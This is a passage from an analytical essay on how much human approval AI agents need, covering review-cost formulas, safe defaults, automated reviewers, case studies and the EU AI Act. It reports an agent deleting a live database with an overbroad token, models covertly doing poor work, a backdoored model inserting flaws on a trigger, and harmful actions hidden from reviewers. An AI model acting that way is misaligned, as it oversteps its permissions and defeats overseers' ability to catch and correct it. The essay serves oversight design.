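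Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile only if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, including any error the reviewer introduces, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If a reviewer adds as many errors as they remove, review is never worthwhile, however large the loss. The weak reviewer in the example is therefore worth using at $5 million only because their mistaken refusals cost little.

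### How long a reviewer should look

So far the catch rate has been a fixed number, but a reviewer can raise it by taking longer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. If someone who looks for a problem takes κ minutes on average to find it, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ at five minutes, one minute of review catches 18 percent of problems, five minutes catch 63 percent and ten minutes catch 86 percent. Each extra minute adds less than the one before. If a minute of review costs θ dollars, the best length is:

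V = κ ln(pH / κθ)

If the result is negative, the best choice is no review. In the worked example, pH is $50 and review costs $2 a minute. The reviewer should spend about eight minutes, which catches 80 percent of harmful actions and prevents $40 of harm for $16. A 30-second review catches less than 10 percent.

The cost of a minute of review depends on what else is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) derives a formula of the same form in which θ is the cost of keeping other tasks in the queue. If a backlog raises θ from $2 to $8 a minute, the best review time in the example falls to about one minute and the catch rate to 20 percent. At $10 or more, the reviewer should approve without looking. A low catch rate can therefore be a sensible response to too many requests, in which case telling reviewers to be more careful would only lengthen the queue.

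Lijo also found that a better AI does not necessarily lead to fewer errors. In his example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while an error that gets through takes up ten hours of someone's time. Checking then saves time only if the AI makes errors in more than 0.85 percent of tasks. A reviewer who knows the AI's error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves, and the share of tasks with an undetected error stays at 0.85 percent until the AI is good enough that nobody needs to check it.

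Underestimating the AI's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. When the AI is wrong often enough that everyone should check something, a reviewer who underestimates the rate tenfold loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, including the time other people spend repairing the damage, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses seven minutes. Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer checking financial briefs. When he understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. Human reviewers may respond differently.

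Calculations that assume a good reviewer can change a great deal if the reviewer is assumed to be less reliable. *READY or Not* (2026) is about companies deciding how much of an agent's work to check. Lowering its assumed success rate for human review from 90 to 80 percent raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76 percent. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies tested had to send every case to a person to reach the required reliability.

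### When the decision window closes

Assuming a constant hourly cost of delay works for an agent whose user is paid by the hour, but not for a gas leak. In *Time-Critical Action*, Horvitz and Seiver (2013) distinguish losses that rise steadily with delay from losses that jump at a deadline. They also include the common case in which the exact deadline is unknown.

To see the difference, we can split the $15 into $5 for the reviewer's time and $10 for delay, then replace the $10 with a $1,000 cost that applies only if the answer arrives after the decision window closes. Answer times average one minute and follow the same type of distribution as in the queue for remote assistants, so the chance that an answer takes longer than t minutes is e^(−t). The harm is again $50,000.

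| Decision window | Chance that the answer is late | Cost of delay and review | Net result, 13.6% catch rate | Net result, 89% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 13.5% | $140.34 | −$133.54 | −$95.84 |
| 5 minutes | 0.67% | $11.74 | −$4.94 | +$32.76 |
| 10 minutes | 0.005% | $5.05 | +$1.75 | +$39.45 |

The average wait is one minute in every row, so counting the same harm for each minute of delay would have given the same answer each time. With the jump in harm included, neither reviewer is worth the delay when the window is two minutes, and both are when it is ten.

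The average window is also misleading when the deadline is uncertain. If the window is equally likely to be two, five or ten minutes, it averages five minutes and 40 seconds. A calculation based on that average would show the strong reviewer gaining about $36 an action, but averaging the costs across the three windows shows a loss of about $8, because most of the cost comes from the short windows. Horvitz and Seiver point out that the starting point can be uncertain too, since a fault may have begun before anyone noticed it.

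The harm from waiting also depends on what the system does by default until it gets an answer. A driverless car that waits at the kerb does much less harm to other people than one that waits in a junction, even if the answer takes equally long. Changing the default can therefore make an approval step worthwhile even if the reviewer gets no faster or better.

In the invented gas valve example, the operator prevented 90 needless closures in a year but responded too late to one real leak. Ignoring the operator's wages, requiring approval is worthwhile only if an explosion does less harm than 90 needless closures. At $20,000 each, those closures would cost $1.8 million, probably less than a destroyed factory would. If closures also put hospital patients at risk, an explosion could do much more harm and approval would still be worthwhile.

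A rule-maker can also ask how likely a leak must be before closing the valve is worthwhile. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, calculate such thresholds for medical emergencies. For the valve, the threshold is:

K / (K + B)

If a needless closure costs $20,000 and closing the valve during a real leak prevents a $5 million loss, closing it is worthwhile when the chance of a leak exceeds 0.4 percent. Two of the 102 requests, or about 2 percent, involved real leaks, so the computer should close the valve without waiting for the operator's telephone call.

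The threshold rises during the wait because B shrinks as the time left to prevent the loss runs out. Once B has halved, closing requires a 0.8 percent chance of a leak, and once closing can no longer prevent anything, even certainty of a leak doesn't justify it. Waiting gives the operator better evidence but makes closing less valuable. Horvitz and Rutledge built a program called Protos to balance these effects. In a simulated breathing emergency, it stopped analysing the patient's symptoms after 20 seconds and advised against a risky ventilation treatment. When the researchers made delay less dangerous, it continued for 40 seconds before giving the same advice.

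### How many actions to leave unreviewed

A company does not have to review everything or nothing. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a formula for the average cost per action when an agent takes a share a of its actions without review:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here c is the cost of one review and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, which corresponds to p × H in the first formula. β measures how far errors spread when other actions are also unreviewed. In one of the book's invented examples, a seller's web page tricks a purchasing agent into treating a competitor as unavailable. The agent then places 40 overpriced orders before the monthly review, though checking the first order could have prevented the other 39.

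To find the cheapest share, take the slope of T and set it to zero:

−c + h + 2βha = 0

a = (c − h) / (2βh)

This is a minimum because the slope increases with a. The table shows the results when β is 1.5, with costs as multiples of c.

| Harm compared with review cost (h/c) | Best share left unreviewed | Cost at that share | Cost if all are reviewed | Cost if none are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78% | 0.73 | 1 | 0.75 |
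| 0.8 | 8% | 0.99 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The book describes the top-row agent's harm as "a third" of the review cost, but a third would give 67 percent. The exact share matters little in either of the first two rows. When h/c is 0.3, reviewing nothing costs only 3 percent more than the best share, and when it is 0.8, reviewing everything costs less than 1 percent more. Reviewing everything in the first case or nothing in the second costs much more.

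With β at 1.5, the best policy is to review nothing if h is a quarter of c or less, and everything if h is at least c. An estimate of the harm that is wrong by a factor of four can therefore reverse the answer. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated h or β from a real deployment.

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 13.6 percent, and the errors they miss spread like unreviewed ones, then when h/c is 0.8 a review prevents harm equal to at most 0.136 × 0.8 × (1 + 2β) = 0.44 times its own cost. The best share to leave unreviewed therefore rises from 8 percent to 100 percent. With a catch rate of 89 percent, the best share is about 3 percent, so the original formula is a fair guide only when reviewers are good at catching errors.

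It also leaves out delay. If waiting costs as much as the review, the full cost of a review doubles and h/c falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Even with perfect reviewers, the best share to leave unreviewed then rises from 8 percent to 50 percent.

Records of past work can show part of this trade-off. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchases to build a simple simulated agent. At each step, the agent either chose the most common next action or passed the decision to a person. Pal and Bhattacharya tested the agent on later purchases from the same log and counted a purchase as safe if every action the agent chose matched what had really happened.

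| Decisions passed to a person, per purchase | Purchases completed safely |
|---|---|
| 1.90 | 45.2% |
| 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 3.02 | 55.6% |

Moving from the first row to the second took about eight extra human decisions for each additional safe purchase, and moving from the second to the third took about 13. At $5 per decision, the second move is worthwhile only if an unsafe purchase does more than about $63 of harm. These figures probably overstate the benefit of human review, because the test treated every decision passed to a person as correct. A modern agent would also make far better choices than one that copies the most common step.

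### Where expected cost misleads

The worked example treated the 0.1 percent chance of harm as known. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 consecutive cases without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that an error rate is below 0.1 percent. After 300 actions without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. The weak reviewer would then prevent anywhere from $0 to $68 of harm per action, so the company could not tell whether a $15 review is worth the money. The uncertainty is greater when cases are similar, because 300 invoices from one supplier provide less evidence than 300 from different suppliers.

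People may not agree on which actions are harmful. Turan had an AI model judge 125 deliberately difficult agent actions while playing different kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe, which left 64 percent needing a person's attention. The pragmatic one considered 87 safe, which left 30 percent. An attacker can also make a harmful action more likely to be approved by hiding it behind harmless ones. In Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones got through 40 percent of the time when the system sent most routine requests for review, but never when it sent about a quarter of them.

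Rare catastrophes need separate treatment because an average loss doesn't show the chance of ruin. Suppose a company with $3 million in reserve takes 100,000 actions a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a $5 million loss. Review costs $5 an action and catches 89 percent of harmful ones. It costs $500,000 a year and prevents an average of $445,000 in losses, so it isn't worthwhile on expected cost alone. But it also cuts the yearly chance of bankruptcy from about 9.5 percent to about 1 percent, and many owners would gladly pay the $55,000 difference for that.

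Lonkar sets a maximum rate for each kind of serious error before testing begins. A system that might exceed any of these limits has to stay under review, however good its average performance. But confirming a limit of one in a million would take about three million cases without an error. For harms that rare, a rule-maker has to rely on knowledge of how the system works and what it can damage. Waiting can also cause a catastrophe, so fear of the worst case does not always favour requiring approval.

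The bankrupt company in this example would lose only its $3 million. Its creditors, customers or victims would bear the other $2 million, although they had no say in the rule. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, a company's calculation can be badly wrong for everyone else. In the worked example with $5 million at stake, the weak reviewer prevents $680 of harm per action. If the company bears only 1 percent of that harm, its benefit is $6.80 per action, and it saves money by dropping the review.

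Making the company pay for the whole loss would correct the calculation, but Darapaneni and colleagues note that this requires records good enough to trace the harm to its cause. It also would not resolve the problem of consent. Horvitz and Rutledge put a value on delay by asking a decision maker to imagine being the patient and to say what risk of death they would accept to avoid the wait, but approval rules usually impose the risk on people without asking them.

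Another approach, which Darapaneni and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, is to judge a rule by what happens to the people it leaves worst off. In the gas valve example, the worst-off are the factory's workers if the operator must approve each closure, and the hospital's patients if the computer acts alone. The rule-maker still needs most of the same numbers, because comparing the two groups requires knowing how likely each is to be harmed and how badly.

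## Setting approval rules for AI agents

A company that wants to calculate what an approval step is worth for its AI agents has few records to work from. It may turn instead to the older accidents, which seem to offer an argument for giving agents more freedom:

1. Waiting for people has caused serious losses.
2. Machines would have done better in the same situations.
3. No cheaper remedy would have prevented the losses.
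4. AI agents resemble those machines.

The randomized trial in Rwanda shows that waiting can do harm, and its result does not depend on famous accidents. The main objection to the claim about losses is that those accidents exaggerate them. The deaths on USS Stark had several other causes, and investigators did not attribute any of the deaths at San Bruno to the slow valves. How much harm results when an AI agent has to wait is still a guess.

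Only some machines would have done better than people. Boeing's MCAS software helped to cause two crashes, whereas the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island was working until the operators cut it back. The machines that did better had good information and a simple action that was nearly always right.

Simpler remedies were often available. The crew of USS Coontz got their weapons ready while they waited for a pilot to answer, and a beacon beside the track could have slowed the train at Angrois. Sometimes, though, there is no time for any remedy that involves a person, as when a fighter pilot has less than a second left to pull up. A simple remedy can also make autonomy safe, because an agent that can easily undo an action has less need to ask first. Whoever writes the approval rules therefore has to look for simpler remedies for each action separately.

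### Do AI agents resemble these machines?

Engineers can test a simple automatic action many times, such as closing a gas valve or, for TCAS, ordering a climb or a descent. Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in tests without a failure, so we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.2 percent, if the tests were typical of later flights. By contrast, an agent with a command line can do almost anything its passwords allow. If it could take 200 kinds of action, testers would need about 334,000 trials without a failure for the same assurance about each kind, and they would still miss harmful sequences of harmless steps.

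In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that a person who types a command knows why, but an agent acts on an interpretation of its task, which can drift. He adds that an agent often cannot tell a live system from a test copy, and that after a mistake it tends to keep going when a person would stop and ask for help. Abdelwahab works for Railway, a cloud company where an agent deleted a customer's database. Railway had an interest in blaming the agent, although he also admits faults in the company's design.

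Defenders of more autonomy can reply that AI systems already do open-ended work well without approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems had to find and repair security flaws with no human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws, repaired 68 percent of those, and discovered 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. This is good evidence of ability but weaker evidence of safety, because a bad repair in a contest does not take down a live system.

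A company can restrict an agent to a few tested actions, such as disconnecting a laptop from the network, so that it can do little more than a pressure valve can. But a valve is triggered by a pressure reading, while an agent decides when to act based on logs, emails and web pages, some of which an attacker may have written. Tests have to cover those decisions as well as the actions.

The accidents therefore support autonomy for particular actions that someone has limited and tested. They do not support giving agents more freedom in general.

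### Six options

A rule-maker has more choices than requiring approval or dropping it.

| Option | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before acting | The action could do great harm, nobody can undo it, and there is time to think | People approve without reading, or the wait does the damage |
| Time limit with a safe default | One outcome is safe even if nobody is watching | No outcome is safe, or people let every timer run out |
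| Veto period | The action is usually right and not urgent | The warning arrives at night or among hundreds of others |
| Advance permission within fixed limits | The agent takes many similar actions, and a limit can cap the harm | The limits are too broad, or many small harms add up |
| Automated reviewer | There are too many requests for people to read | The reviewer has the same blind spots as the agent |
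| Acting first, with review and undo | The undo is complete and someone has tested it | Secrets have leaked, money has gone, or nobody reviews |

Approval and a veto can involve the same person reading the same message, but if the person doesn't reply, approval blocks the action and a veto allows it. Suppose the person sees 80 percent of messages in time and recognises half of the harmful actions among those. A veto then stops 40 percent of harmful actions. Approval stops 60 percent, because it also blocks the 20 percent that the person doesn't see in time, but it holds up 20 percent of harmless actions for the same reason.

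A time limit on waiting for approval needs a default for what the agent does when time runs out, and someone needs to have checked that default for each type of action. One software assistant without such a default stopped waiting for its user and cancelled a research meeting by mistake.

With advance permission, a person decides before an emergency what an AI agent may do. Ghanem calls the limits on that permission an "action envelope" and wants an accountable person to set them. Limits are easy to draw too broadly. For example, Anthropic regards permission to run any Python program as practically the same as permission to run any command. Limits can also be absolute. Anthropic designed its automated reviewer never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to run the command personally or leave the automatic mode.

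The weakness of an automated reviewer is that it may find the same situations difficult as the agent does. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability:

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the agent's chance of making an error in a given situation, t is the reviewer's chance of missing it, E is the average over all situations, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when b and t tend to be high together. Suppose half of the situations are easy, with b at 1 percent and t at 5 percent, and half are hard, with b at 9 percent and t at 35 percent. Multiplying the averages, 5 and 20 percent, gives an estimate that 1 percent of actions contain an error the reviewer misses. The actual rate is 1.6 percent, because the agent makes most of its errors in the situations where the reviewer is most likely to miss them.

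An auditor can measure whether a reviewer shares the agent's blind spots by comparing how often it misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors from another source. Anthropic's reviewer missed 11 percent of planted commands. If it missed the agent's own harmful commands three times as often, it would catch 67 percent of them instead of 89. Nobody has published that ratio for a coding agent and its reviewer. Ghanem cites two 2026 experiments in which programs written by different AI models failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict, so a reviewer from another company may still share the agent's blind spots. A conventional program that checks one fixed property, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit, does not share them.

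Software can also choose among the options for each action. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to decide whether an agent should carry out an action, ask a person or refuse. If refusal is the most probable answer, the agent refuses. Otherwise, the model calculates:

q = p(execute) / [p(execute) + p(ask)]

The agent acts if q is at or above a threshold the company chooses. If p(execute) is 60 percent and p(ask) is 30 percent, q is 60 / (60 + 30), or 67 percent. The agent would then act at a company with a threshold of 50 percent but ask at a hospital with a threshold of 80 percent. Raising the threshold makes the agent ask more needless questions and miss fewer necessary ones.

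Existing models often ask for approval too much or too little. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, asked needlessly about only 3.7 percent of the actions it could have carried out without approval, but went ahead with more than 57 percent of those it should have asked about. Chen and colleagues report that their model kept both error rates low. Two language models supplied the correct answers for the test and the researchers settled disagreements, so the scores measure agreement with those answers, not harm prevented.

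### Deleting a production database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment and that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had found a token, a kind of password for programs, that gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and says the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab writes that the backups only appeared to be gone and that Railway recovered all the data.

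A person watching could not have reacted in nine seconds. An approval prompt might have helped, but the command identified the database only by a string of letters and digits, so the user could have mistaken the database for a test copy. An automated reviewer could have made the same mistake unless it was able to look up the string.

Railway already had a better safeguard on its website, where customers who deleted a database had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions requested by a program took effect immediately, but Railway has since added the same delay for them. The delay rarely causes problems, because companies seldom need to destroy data within two days. Limiting the agent's permissions in advance could have prevented even the attempt, since Railway also offers tokens that work in only one environment of one project.

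A sensible rule would let the agent use such a token to delete test data and require a person to approve the permanent erasure of live data. If nobody answers, the data should stay. The agent also must not be able to shorten the delay or erase the backups. In the rare case where deletion is urgent, such as when personal data appears on a public page, the agent can take the page offline and leave the erasure to a person.

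### Isolating a computer under attack

Isolating a computer means cutting its network connection so that an intruder cannot use it to reach other machines. Waiting for approval is much more dangerous here. Cybersecurity Dive reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, another security company, found an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*. An engineer who approves the isolation within ten minutes could stop an average intruder from reaching a second computer, but would be too late to stop the fastest ones.

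ReliaQuest, a security vendor that may benefit from its own advice, advises companies to isolate computers automatically when the signs of an attack are strong. The short windows still support doing so, at least for computers that a company can do without for an hour. Suppose that isolating a computer in time prevents $50,000 of damage, and that a false alarm costs $200 on an employee's laptop and $100,000 on a busy server. Under the threshold used for the gas valve, the company should isolate the laptop once the chance of an attack exceeds 0.4 percent, and the server once it exceeds 67 percent.

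It therefore makes sense to give the agent advance permission to isolate laptops. The limits on that permission should include a maximum number of isolations per hour, because an attacker who can fake the signs of an intrusion could otherwise use the agent to shut the company down. An automated reviewer would not prevent this if it read the same faked logs.

For an important server, the agent can ask a person for approval and set a short time limit. If nobody answers in time, the agent could take a smaller step by default, such as blocking large transfers of data out of the network, so that staff can keep using the server. A veto period would help the intruder as much as an approval step does, because the agent has to wait in both cases. Ghanem would let an agent isolate a live server without approval only if the organisation has tested an automatic way to restore it. The test matters because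 a server may not restart cleanly after losing its connection in the middle of a transaction.

### Sending a payment

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) records the case of Lobstar Wilde, an agent to which OpenAI employee Nik Pash had given a cryptocurrency wallet. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that strangers had created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and given the agent 5 percent of all the tokens. The agent then crashed and lost its memory of the gift. When somebody online asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 worth of tokens to send. It checked its balance only afterwards, mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the new purchase, and sent them all.

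Pash valued the tokens at about $450,000 and the OECD at $441,000, although selling so many at once would probably have brought in less. Nobody could reverse the transfer. Requiring a person to approve each gift might not have caught the mistake if the prompt showed only the number of tokens. A limit of $500 per payment would have blocked the transfer if the wallet enforced the limit and counted in dollars. The wallet would also need a daily limit, because an agent can make hundreds of small payments.

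Payments above the limit can usually wait for a person's approval, since paying an invoice late costs little compared with losing a large sum. If nobody responds, the agent should not pay. For large payments to regular suppliers, though, a one-day veto period may be enough if an accountant checks the list of pending payments every morning. Paying first and reversing the payment later works only where the bank can recover the money.

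Limits also help against people who try to trick an agent into giving them money. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attackers hid instructions in material that the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with automated review, while 42 of 720 succeeded against an OpenAI model with its own reviewer. But zero successes in 720 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 percent. At that rate, an agent that received 1,000 such messages a day could be tricked by four of them.

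### When an agent should have more freedom

*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which appeared in July 2026, sets out when an agent should act with less human approval. Ghanem writes about software security, but the conditions apply more widely:

- Someone can reverse the action.
- An independent check exists, and someone has measured how well it works.
- The decision window is shorter than a competent review.
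- There are so many requests that people would approve them by reflex.
- Delay helps an attacker.

Ghanem would let an agent act with nobody watching only if all of these conditions hold: the action can be undone quickly and automatically, the possible harm is small, an independent check exists, and attackers cannot influence the decision. Sorting security alerts is an example. If an action is too urgent for review, the agent may take it within fixed limits while a person supervises, provided that the action is easy to reverse or check. Only people may change those limits, retrain the agent or switch off a safeguard.

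The paper is inconsistent about urgent actions that nobody can undo, such as remotely erasing a stolen laptop. In one passage, Ghanem allows automatic action only if it is reversible, but the detailed rules allow a good independent check instead. Ghanem also writes that if an action falls outside the limits and cannot wait, the agent should not be able to take it at all. Applying the cost formula may show that withholding autonomy in this way does more harm than an occasional mistake.

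Ghanem reports no new experiments and presents the main claims as hypotheses. One is that when there are many requests, carefully auditing a sample of an agent's actions catches more errors than approving each action. This is doubtful for errors that happen only once, because auditors who perfectly check one action in 20 find 5 percent of them, and only after the damage. Anthropic's testers stopped about the same share before the damage, even after more than 50 prompts. Sampling does better when errors repeat, because finding one can prevent hundreds more.

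### Reasons to keep people in charge

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that responsibility becomes unclear when people give up control completely. They would let AI decide routine, low-risk matters alone, have people supervise medium-risk ones, and allow AI only to assist with high-risk ones. Grading by risk alone ignores how much time a person has to decide. Hitting the ground is a very high risk for a fighter pilot, but warnings that left the decision to the pilot did not reduce the accident rate.

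Accountability is a strong reason to name a person who sets an agent's limits and answers for the results. It is a weaker reason to have someone approve every action, since a reviewer without the time or information to refuse can become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over. For payments, the law may leave little choice about who is liable. Chandler Fang, whose company T54 develops a standard for payments by agents, told Fortune (2026) that the financial system can currently only pass all liability back to a human. Whoever is liable should at least be able to set the agent's limits.

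People need practice because they get worse at taking over a job they have stopped doing, as can happen to pilots who rarely fly by hand. But answering permission prompts is poor practice for running a database. Ghanem suggests scheduling regular work without the AI and testing whether people can still find planted faults unaided. Both take working time, which should be counted in any estimate of what the agent saves.

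The argument about the agent's aims is the hardest to answer. OpenAI's finding that models can covertly do poor work suggests that an agent might have aims that conflict with its user's. If so, a long record of good behaviour is less reassuring than the same record from a valve, which has no aims. Ghanem cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert security flaws when a particular trigger appeared. The behaviour persisted through later safety training, and such a model could pass every test that didn't include the trigger.

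Limits that the agent cannot change protect better against this risk than approving each action, because they work whatever the agent's aims are. A way to stop the agent that does not depend on the agent or on a similar model also protects better than approving each action. A company that takes this risk seriously should be slow to widen the limits just because nothing has gone wrong so far.

### What the EU AI Act requires

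The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* divides into two groups. One covers uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The other covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A coding agent would not normally belong to either group, but an agent that screens job applicants would probably belong to the first.

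According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
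- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, so it can be enough for someone to monitor the system and intervene when needed. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it is deemed disproportionate.

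Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new. For each task, a developer therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a "safe state" to stop in.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose developers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

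Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum for the share of dangerous actions that reviewers must catch, and it is not yet settled how regulators will test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The choice of test could determine how much the law achieves. A permission prompt like the one in Anthropic's experiment might satisfy a checklist, even though most testers approved the dangerous command.
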